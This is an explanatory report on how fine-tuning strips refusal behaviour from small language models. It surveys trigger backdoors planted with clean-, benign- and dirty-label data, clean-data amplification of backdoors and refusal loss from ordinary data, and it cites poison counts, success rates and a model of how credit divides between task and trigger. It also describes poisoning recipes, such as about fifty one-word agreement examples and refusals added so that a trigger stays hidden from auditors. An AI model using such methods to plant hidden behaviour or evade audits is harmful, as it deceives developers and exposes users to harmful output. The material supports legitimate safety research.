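# Clean-label and noisy fine-tuning attacks on the safety of small language models, and the effect of model size

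## Safety training, fine-tuning and how an attack is measured

A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece, and a chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of this further training is meant to teach the model to refuse requests for help with something dangerous or illegal. Anyone with access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can undo the refusals even when nothing in the new data is harmful. The data may contain a hidden trigger, which is a word, phrase or topic in the prompt that switches on behaviour planted in training, or they may be merely noisy or ordinary. Small language models, those with up to about 5 billion parameters (roughly, weights), are reputed to be easier to attack,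 though researchers disagree about how size affects the risk.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A developer starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Training it to refuse harmful requests then takes up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with the answers it should give. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on protecting fine-tuning services, describes the safety data as harmful requests paired with refusals. Preference tuning comes next, often using direct preference optimization (DPO). Each prompt has two answers, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a checking program or a second model rewards the good ones.

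Most companies don't publish the contents of their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on its open model family, gives the breakdown. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, safety prompts make up about 90,000 of the 2.27 million supervised fine-tuning examples (4%) and 11,881 of the 200,000 preference pairs (6%). The reinforcement learning mix has no safety category.

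Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how each stage affected that model and its plainer "Instruct" version. On SORRY-Bench, a standard set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After SFT the rate was 3.0% for the Instruct version and 8.9% for the reasoning version. Preference tuning then raised the rate in both, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 3.9% and 7.6%, respectively. SFT therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers. The rise after preference tuning is perhaps unsurprising for the reasoning model, because its preference pairs contrast a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and these differ more in quality than in safety.

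Preference tuning can fail on a very small model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model of 1 billion parameters whose developers tried DPO three times before turning to SFT. In one attempt the training statistics were almost perfect, but the model refused none of 16 harmful requests that were not in its training data. DPO does seem to help models distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained by SFT on Hausa safety data wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut that to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt.

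### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning by a later user is usually SFT again, on different data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as follows. The training set holds *m* examples, each with a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and a target answer *a*. Starting from the released weights θ, training looks for a change Δθ that solves

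$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

The model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the target answer, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that probability, adjusts the weights slightly to raise it, and repeats this with the next batch of examples. The training objective covers only the new examples and has no term for behaviour learned earlier, so the model's tendency to refuse survives only to the extent that the updates don't change it.

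Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For each frozen *d* × *k* matrix *W* that it adapts, LoRA adds a *d* × *r* matrix *B* and an *r* × *k* matrix *A*, where *r* is much smaller than *d* and *k*. The model then computes with *W* plus a scaled copy of the product *BA*. If *W* is 2,048 × 2,048, it holds about 4.2 million numbers, while with *r* = 16 the two added matrices hold 65,536 in total, or 1.6% as many. LoRA is attractive mainly because it saves memory. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), it is justified by the hypothesis that the changes fine-tuning needs are also low-rank, meaning that a few directions of change capture most of them.

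*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with markedly different structures. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* reviews experiments in which LoRA preserved more of what the model had already learned, while full fine-tuning fitted the new data more closely. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) argues that clean data erase planted triggers more readily under full fine-tuning, where every weight can change. A result obtained with one method may therefore not hold for the other.

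### Who fine-tunes small models, and who can interfere

Small language models can run on devices that cannot run large ones. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, describe their use on desktops, smartphones, wearables and in cars, where local processing shortens delays and keeps private data on the device. Such models often serve a narrow task, and LoRA lets a single developer do the necessary fine-tuning. Running a model locally also removes some protection. A cloud provider can filter answers and trace abuse through its logs, but a phone has little computing power to spare for a filter, and no provider has logs of an offline model's use.

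The people who could tamper with such a model differ in how much they control. A user who has the weights and runs the whole training process is the most powerful. A customer of a fine-tuning service controls only the uploaded data, and *Antibody* allows for customers who include harmful examples by accident. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) considers a contractor, annotator or dataset provider who can slip a few examples into somebody else's training set but cannot change the weights or the training program. Unlike the customer, this attacker has to get the examples past an inspection by the model's owner. The contributor in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) is weaker still, and may add instructions to examples supplied by a company but may not alter the answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by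 Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), also describes a route that bypasses the training set, in which an attacker publishes a ready-made LoRA adapter that users download and merge into their own models.

A developer can accidentally fine-tune a model on harmful data, with no attacker involved. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but selects its training data imperfectly and trains the model on articles that lean one way.

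### Four kinds of training example

The terms "dirty-label" and "clean-label" come from classification, where every training text has a label. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the classical definitions. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker inserts a trigger into a text and changes its label to the one they want, which a careful reader of the data will notice. In a clean-label attack, the attacker inserts the trigger but keeps the correct label. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* shows how this can work with product reviews. The attacker adds the trigger only to favourable reviews, all correctly labelled "positive". The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, and may later classify a hostile review as positive because it contains the trigger.

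In a chat model, the "label" is a free-text answer, and researchers use the term "clean-label" more loosely. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) counts an example as clean-label if the answer is meaningful and grammatical. Bowen and colleagues apply the term to correct but lopsided data with no trigger. Tan and colleagues draw a stricter and useful distinction between a clean-label example, which keeps its original answer, and a benign-label example, which has a harmless answer chosen by the attacker, such as a single word of agreement. The made-up examples below use "marmalade" as the trigger.

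| Kind | Trigger | Answer in the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | Yes | Correct and unchanged | A warm hotel review containing the stray word "marmalade", marked "positive" |
| Benign-label | Usually | Harmless, but chosen by the attacker | A question about museum opening hours ending in "marmalade", answered only with "Certainly" |
| Dirty-label | Often | Wrong or harmful | An angry hotel review containing "marmalade", marked "positive" |
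| Noisy data | No | Mismatched, corrupted, false or unselected | A question about baking bread, followed by an answer about train times |

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training set, and the poisoning rate is their share of that set. For example, 50 poisoned examples in a training set of 5,000 give a poisoning rate of 1%.

### The ten examples of 2023

Much of the concern about fine-tuning comes from work by Qi and colleagues. They studied two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. "Aligned" here means a chat model as released, after refusal training and before any further fine-tuning. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers rated 5.

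Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, which are dirty-label examples without a trigger, raised that rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. With fifty examples, Llama-2 reached 80.3%. The developers had used thousands of examples or more to train the models to refuse. Ordinary data also raised the rate, but by less. After training on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. After training on Dolly, a similar set, the rates were 23.9% and 12.1%.

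Neither model was small as this report uses the term. Llama-2-7b-Chat has 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not published the size of the other. *RefusalGuard* (2026) later repeated the ten-example test on newer models, using LoRA. Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both ended up giving harmful answers to more than 70% of harmful requests, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model failed in the same way.

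### What the measures count

Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, whatever the quality of the answer. A program can easily estimate it by counting the answers that contain no stock phrases of refusal, but this estimate can be badly wrong. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword search, but 2.7% according to a judge that looked at content. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

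The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, as judged by a human or, far more often, another model. Triggered attacks need two ASRs, one with the trigger in the prompt and one without. In a side experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 refusals that did not. The harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the trigger but 4.2% without it, close to the original model's 1.8%, so an auditor who did not know the trigger would have seen almost nothing wrong.

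A graded score also asks how useful the harmful answer is. This fits what a determined attacker wants, which *A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines as a model that complies and keeps its general ability. The best-known such measure is StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

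$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

StrongREJECT scores answers from 0 to 1, giving 0 to refusals and to answers that are neither specific nor convincing. Souly and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On average, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.484, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) likewise found that judges that split the question into parts agreed better with humans. The choice of judge matters more for small models because some produce repetitive text when they comply, as Wang and colleagues observed of the TinyLlama family.

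The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama-2, the content judge found no successes with one answer per request. With a hundred answers per request, half the requests succeeded at least once.

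Finally, a safety score measured after fine-tuning is hard to interpret without the score from before, because the model may already have been answering harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested 59 small models as released, and 37.3% of them gave harmful answers to more than half of plainly worded harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues account for this by subtracting the score before fine-tuning from the score after it.

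### One hundred requests

In this invented example, a small model receives 100 harmful requests, once each. Before fine-tuning, it refuses 90. Of the other ten answers, six are empty rambling (*s* = *c* = 1, score 0) and four are specific and harmful (*s* = *c* = 4, score 0.75). Its owner then fine-tunes it on data containing a trigger and repeats the test twice, once without the trigger and once with it. With the trigger, some of the harmful answers are vague (*s* = 3, *c* = 2, score 0.375).

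| | Before | After, without trigger | After, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 85 | 20 |
| Empty answers | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| Vague harmful answers | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Specific harmful answers | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| **Harmful compliance** | 10% | 15% | 80% |
| **ASR** | 4% | 8% | 50% |
| **Mean graded score** | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The last entry is (30 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.375) / 100. Subtracting the starting score, as Bowen and colleagues do, leaves a gain of 0.27 with the trigger and 0.03 without. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as a success only if its graded score exceeds 0.5. That rule excludes the vague answers, so the ASR with the trigger is 30%, compared with 80% for harmful compliance on the same hundred answers. The choice of requests also changes the result. Tan and colleagues test only on requests that the model answered safely before fine-tuning, so their starting ASR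 is zero by construction. Here that rule would remove the four requests that drew harmful answers before fine-tuning. If those four also drew harmful answers with the trigger, the ASR would be 46 out of 96, or 48%.

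## How clean-label triggers switch refusal off

Clean-label attacks began with image classifiers. They work like the attack on product reviews, but the trigger is a small pattern. The attacker adds this pattern to some of the training photographs of a target class, say "bird". The aim is to create what *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes as a strong correlation between trigger and class, so that the trained model will label a truck with the pattern as a bird. For a classifier, the ASR is the share of test images from other classes that the model puts in the target class when they contain the trigger.

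### Why true labels need more poison

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) compared poisoning with false and true labels on 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With false labels, about 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the set) made the attack very effective. With true labels, the attack failed with fewer than 300 poisoned images. Even with 1,250, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

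The model can correctly classify a bird photograph with a pattern in the corner from the wings and beak, so it doesn't need to learn anything about the pattern. If a truck photograph with the same pattern is labelled "bird", the model can fit that label only by using the pattern or by memorising the picture.

The usual training procedure widens the gap because each example raises the score of its labelled class with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that label. Suppose a partly trained model gives "bird" a probability of 0.98 for a real bird with the pattern and 0.02 for a truck with the pattern that is mislabelled "bird". The real bird then raises the "bird" score with a strength of 0.02, and the truck raises it with a strength of 0.98, which is 49 times as large.

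Turner and colleagues tested this explanation by making the poisoned birds harder for a model to recognise, with changes so slight that a person would still call them birds. Seventy-five such images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. The researchers also tested the model on the poisoned training images with the pattern removed, and its error stayed high throughout training, so the model was recognising those images by the pattern and had learned little from the birds.

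Text classifiers show a similar gap. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* used an 80-million-parameter model to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Adding a trigger to 181 favourable reviews, 5% of that class, gave an ASR of 99.2%, compared with 9.9% after fine-tuning on clean reviews. With flipped labels, poisoning 0.5% of a class was enough for a very high ASR on the same collection, and 20 mislabelled reviews from two other collections gave 100%. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) likewise concludes that clean-label attacks on images generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often. The required rate varies, however. The film-review experiments needed 4% to 5% for a moderate to high ASR, while an earlier study cited in the same paper needed only 1%.

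### What "clean" means when the answer is free text

The idea carries over to refusal if we treat a chat model as a classifier with two kinds of response, helping and refusing. A strict clean-label attack would add the trigger to harmless questions and keep their ordinary helpful answers. The attacker would hope that the model links the trigger with helping, and then helps with a harmful request that contains it. But a question about baking bread is plainly harmless, so the model can predict a helpful answer without the trigger. Turner and colleagues found the same difficulty with birds. Adding the trigger to harmful requests and keeping the refusals would be worse for the attacker, because it would link the trigger with refusing.

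The published attacks on refusal get around this by writing new answers, which makes them benign-label attacks, though not all the papers use that term. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses "clean-label jailbreak" for harmless questions paired with specially written affirmative answers. *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar attack "clean-data". Tan and colleagues say "benign-label", but in their main experiment the poisoned prompts are harmful requests and the answer is a single word of agreement. That word is harmless as text, but it is the wrong response to a request that should be refused, so in this respect the example is more like a mislabelled example than a clean-label one.

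| Study | Poisoned prompts | Answers | Its own term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Images of the target class | Original label | Label-consistent |
| Tan and colleagues, main experiment | Harmful requests | One word of agreement | Benign-label |
| Tan and colleagues, second experiment | Harmless requests | One word of agreement | Benign-label |
| Kong and colleagues | Harmless questions | New harmless answers that begin by agreeing | Clean-data |
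| Shen and colleagues | Harmless questions | New affirmative answers | Clean-label |

### Fifty one-word answers

In a November 2025 study, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Of the Llama models, only the 1-billion-parameter one is small by the definition used here. The researchers first gave each model 5,000 harmful requests and kept those it answered safely, as judged by GPT-4o. They added a one-word trigger to some of these requests and paired them with a one-word answer of agreement. An equal number of other harmful requests had no trigger and kept their refusals. Ordinary instructions made up the rest of the training set.

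The researchers used 5 to 250 poisoned examples for the Llama models and up to 400 for GPT-3.5. The full training sets had 1,000 to 10,000 examples for Llama and either 1,000 or 2,500 for GPT-3.5. For each Llama setting, the researchers trained three times and reported the median. They tested each model on 100 of the safely answered requests they had kept out of training, once with the trigger and once without.

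In the 1-billion-parameter model, the ASR with the trigger rose steeply once the poison count passed about 50 and levelled off at around 80%. Without the trigger, it stayed below 15%. The 8-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The ASR was almost the same for common and rare trigger words.

The threshold also stayed near 50 as the training set grew. Fifty examples are 5% of a set of 1,000 but 0.5% of a set of 10,000, so Tan and colleagues conclude that the threshold depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training set. However, they matched every poisoned example with a refusal, so a set with 50 poisoned examples also contains 50 untriggered refusals, and the threshold could depend on both numbers.

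GPT-3.5 had a similar threshold but a different outcome. Above about 50 poisoned examples, it answered nearly every triggered request with only the word of agreement, so its ASR with the trigger was close to zero. When it was fine-tuned on sets of 1,000 examples, its ASR without the trigger was about 15%, which means the trigger made the model safer.

Tan and colleagues suggest that heavier safety training has taught GPT-3.5 to separate agreeing to a request from supplying the content. That may be right, but GPT-3.5 may simply have learned to agree and stop, because every poisoned answer in the training data ends after one word. If so, the Llama models' behavior is what needs explaining, because they continued past the point where the training answers ended. The comparison is also less reliable because OpenAI's service chose its own training settings for GPT-3.5.

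In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues removed every harmful request from the training data, including those with refusals, so the trigger and the word of agreement appeared only with harmless prompts. The 1-billion-parameter model's ASR was about 20% with the trigger and 5% without, and GPT-3.5's stayed near zero. The models also needed around 150 poisoned examples, instead of 50, before they agreed every time. As with image classifiers, poisoned examples had less effect, and more were needed, when the response suited the prompt. However, removing the harmful requests also removed the untriggered refusals, so the two experiments differ in more than whether the responses suit the prompts.

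### Agreeing, then continuing

A triggered attack of this kind has two steps. The model must agree, and it must then go on to write something harmful. If *T* means that the trigger is in the prompt, *A* that the model agrees and *H* that the answer is harmful, then

$$P(H \mid T) = P(A \mid T)\,P(H \mid A, T) + P(\text{not } A \mid T)\,P(H \mid \text{not } A, T)$$

The left-hand side is the ASR with the trigger. For example, if a model agrees to half of the triggered requests, continues harmfully after 80% of those agreements, and gives a harmful answer to 10% of the rest, its ASR is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If a model always agrees, the second term is zero and the ASR equals the rate of harmful continuation. Above the threshold, Tan and colleagues' models agreed nearly every time, so their ASR is close to their rate of harmful continuation.

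| Model and poisoned prompts | Agrees | ASR with trigger | Harmful continuation, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, harmful requests | About 100% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Llama 1B, harmless requests only | About 100% | About 20% | About 20% |
| GPT-3.5, harmful requests | About 100% | About 0% | About 0% |

The first step is the same in all three rows, which differ only in the second. Across the Llama experiments, between 60% and 80% of triggered requests led to a harmful continuation. The agreement rate varied much less from run to run than the ASR. Teaching a model to say one word in response to a trigger seems easy, but what follows the word depends on the model and on the kind of prompt that contained the trigger in training.

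Kong and colleagues had the same problem with larger models. They fine-tuned four aligned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 500 examples each, 50 of them poisoned, and all the questions were harmless. When the poisoned answers began with only a word of agreement, the ASR with the trigger was between 5.8% and 12.5%, as judged by GPT-4o. The models often agreed at first and then refused.

For GLM-4-9B, one of the four models, the same attack had an ASR of 80.8% under a rule-based judge and 12.5% under GPT-4o. The gap resembles the one that Nguyen and colleagues found between keyword search and a content judge. The low ASR may also be due to the use of only 50 poisoned examples, since the models of Tan and colleagues agreed reliably at about 150 when trained on harmless prompts.

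### Fuller answers, harmless and harmful

The ASR rose sharply when Kong and colleagues gave the poisoned questions longer answers that were still harmless. Across the four models, it was 73.3% to 79.2% with the trigger and 2.5% to 11.7% without it. After fine-tuning on clean data alone, the same models had an ASR of 3.3% to 4.2%. Randomly chosen triggers were less effective than the one the researchers had tuned by computer, so some of the increase came from the tuning rather than the longer answers.

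Shen and colleagues ran a second test in a paper that mainly aims to train poisoned models to name their own triggers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned. When the poisoned examples paired harmless questions with affirmative answers, the ASR was 67.3% with the trigger and 14.3% without it. When they paired harmful requests with harmful answers, the ASR was 79.4% with the trigger and 14.5% without it. So in this model, poisoning without harmful text achieved most of the effect of poisoning with it. The 12-point gap could partly reflect differences in the ordinary data, which came from different collections in the two training sets.

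Training on openly harmful answers can make the model stop refusing even without the trigger, which is a drawback for the attacker. Kong and colleagues tried five such attacks on Llama-3-8B. The ASR was between 64% and 75% with the trigger and between 66% and 73% without it, so the trigger had almost no effect. Not every such attack does this. Shen and colleagues measured an ASR of 14.5% without the trigger. Their training set had 9,000 ordinary examples, while that of Kong and colleagues had 450.

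Kong and colleagues then added harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, as 10% of the data. The five attacks now had an ASR of 5% or less without the trigger, but still 52% to 67% with it. Qi and colleagues got a similar separation when they trained GPT-3.5 on equal numbers of triggered harmful answers and untriggered refusals. In both cases, the refusal examples taught the model to refuse when the trigger was absent, but the attack still worked when it was present, which made the harm harder to notice.

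### When clean data create the backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that clean data can go further and produce a backdoor that the poisoned examples do not produce alone. Their main experiment relies on an earlier finding that a model's output can pass a trait to a copy of the same model even when the output has no visible connection to the trait.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then gave it prompts that mentioned a particular first name and asked it to continue a list of numbers. The resulting lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the original model had written for prompts with another name or no name. A copy fine-tuned on this mixture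 answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that contained the name and to none of the prompts without it.

Longer training does not explain the result. When the model was trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, it still gave no German answers, and with twenty times as many poisoned lists, at most 4.0% of its answers were in German. The researchers also kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was zero with no poisoned examples, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell to zero when all were poisoned.

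Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with traits that need no hidden transmission. In one experiment, the poisoned answers were outdated names of American birds, and the planted trait was a tendency to write like someone from the nineteenth century. In another, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criterion, as its standing instructions told it to, and the researchers then counted misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They also trained a small image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, and tested whether the patch would make it misclassify other digits.

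| Planted behaviour, with trigger | Poison alone | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| German answers, Gemma-3-4B | 0% | 98.7% |
| Nineteenth-century manner, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Other digits read as 7, image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Gemma-3-4B (about 4 billion parameters) is the only small language model in the table. Its rise in misaligned answers is modest, especially as the original model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same instructions. The digit experiment is the best controlled, because every run had the same number of training steps. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 raised the misreading rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 correctly labelled examples of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

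The clean data have to resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate fell to zero. In the misalignment experiment, one set of general instructions still had some effect, with a rate of 9.7%. To learn the trait, Qwen3-8B also needed a minimum amount of poison, about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones.

A model that can predict an answer from an example's ordinary content will ignore the trigger. Turner and colleagues had also faced this problem, and made the ordinary content harder to use. Clarke and colleagues instead leave the poisoned examples unchanged and add others with the same ordinary content but without the trait, so that only the trigger accounts for the difference.

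### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a small statistical model. Each training example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers, say) and the trigger, which only poisoned examples contain. Let the strength of the trait be 1 in each poisoned answer and 0 in each clean one. Fine-tuning has to divide the credit for the trait between the task, *b*₁, and the trigger, *b*₂. Leaving out random noise, it chooses the values that minimise

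$$n_p(1-b_1-b_2)^2 + q\,n_c\,b_1^2 + a\,b_1^2 + c\,b_2^2$$

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples and the second is the error on the clean ones, where *q* runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poison to 1 for clean data that match it exactly. The last two terms penalise changes from the original model. The constant *a* is much smaller than *c* because the task fills the whole prompt and answer while the trigger is one name, so a small change in how the model treats the task has a large effect.

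Setting the two derivatives to zero gives the trigger's share of the credit, which the paper calls *L*:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

An ordinary chat prompt may contain the trigger but doesn't contain the task, so *L* is also the strength of the trait a user would see. For illustration, the paper sets *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. Dividing these constants and all the counts by 50 leaves *L* unchanged, so the calculations here use *a* = 1 and *c* = 30. With 100 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the denominator is 1 + 30/100 + 30/1 = 31.3, and *L* is 0.03. With 100 matching clean examples added, the denominator is 1 + 30/100 + 30/101, or about 1.6, and *L* is 0.63.

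| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match (*q*) | Credit to task | Credit to trigger (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | – | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the model has learned the trait but associates it with the task, so chat users won't encounter it. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so adding them weakens this association and leads the model to associate the trait with the trigger instead. Unrelated data don't change how strongly the model associates the trait with the task relative to the trigger. With only ten poisoned examples, *L* cannot exceed 0.25, however many clean examples there are.

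Multiplied by 50 again, the counts in the first and fourth rows match the German experiment, which used 5,000 poisoned lists with either no clean lists or 100,000. The values of *L* for these rows, 0.03 and 0.76, are close to the measured 0% and 72.0%, but this is weak evidence for the formula because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, and *L* measures the strength of a tendency, which need not equal a percentage of answers. The shape of the curve is better evidence. For a training set of fixed size, the formula predicts a peak at a poisoned share of one half or less, and the peak in the experiment was at 30%.

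Measurements of the models' internal states are consistent with this account. The researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's internal state from the original's in the direction that an instruction to speak German would move it. Training on poison alone moved it a short way on every prompt, by 100 units with the name and 51 without. Training on a mixture moved it 600 units with the name and hardly at all without it.

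The formula is also wrong in some cases. It implies that poisoned data alone will never work in any quantity, yet Gemma-3-4B learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. It also omits the training algorithm, although Gemma-3-4B never learned the trait when trained with a simpler algorithm than the usual one. Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

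The traits planted in these experiments are mainly a language, a writing style and a general tendency to give misaligned answers, not a loss of refusal. The experiment with the most openly harmful training data, a collection of risky financial advice, did not show the effect. In that experiment, the poisoned examples alone made the model misaligned, and clean data only confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. The harmful-answer attacks of Kong and colleagues follow the same pattern.

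The question is still open for benign-label attacks on refusal. When Kong and colleagues added refusals to the training data for their own attack on Llama-3-8B, the ASR with the trigger rose only from 79.2% to 81.7%, while the ASR without it fell from 11.7% to zero. But nine-tenths of their original training set already consisted of ordinary questions and answers without the trigger, which may have given the model enough contrast. The training sets of Tan and colleagues also always included ordinary examples. Neither group trained a model on the poisoned examples alone, the comparison that showed the effect in the German experiment.

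## Noisy and ordinary data that weaken refusal without a trigger

A fine-tuning set can weaken refusal even if nobody has planted a trigger in it. It may be an ordinary collection of questions and answers, or a small selection of harmless examples that weaken refusal far more than most. It may also contain corrupted answers, such as garbled text or replies to a different question, though there is little evidence on whether these weaken refusal. How much refusal a model loses depends on the examples and the training settings.

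### Ordinary and specialist data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate from almost zero to 16.1% by training it on Alpaca. Later results for small models range from almost no change to harmful answers on most requests.

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small chat models on medical, legal and financial data, using LoRA and training sets of 9,502 to 15,000 examples. Each fine-tuned model received 200 harmful requests. The score is the share of answers that contain no stock refusal phrase, so it measures harmful compliance, not ASR.

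| Model | Before | After medical data | After legal data | After financial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Each figure after fine-tuning is the mean of three training runs. TinyLlama refused nothing before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall. The other two models lost few refusals, and some of the changes are no larger than the differences between runs.

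The first version of the paper reported that legal data raised Llama 3.2 1B's rate to about 70%. The keyword search had missed refusals in which the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Correcting the search lowered the figure to 10.2%.

Gemma lost more refusals when it was trained on data meant to make it safer. Paramkusham trained it on 10,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements about which answers are more helpful and less harmful, and its harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. Most of the preferred answers in that collection are helpful replies, not refusals, so the training mainly rewarded answering.

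Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, also found small effects, in a larger model and under harsher tests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then attacked it with prompts automatically optimised to defeat refusal. The average ASR was 18.8% before fine-tuning, 20.4% after training on Alpaca, and between 20.0% and 21.7% after training on engineering, legal or cybersecurity data. Two openly harmful datasets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. The specialist sets were small, with 476 to 1,131 examples, and the researchers stopped each run once the training error fell to a fixed level, so longer runs might have done more damage.

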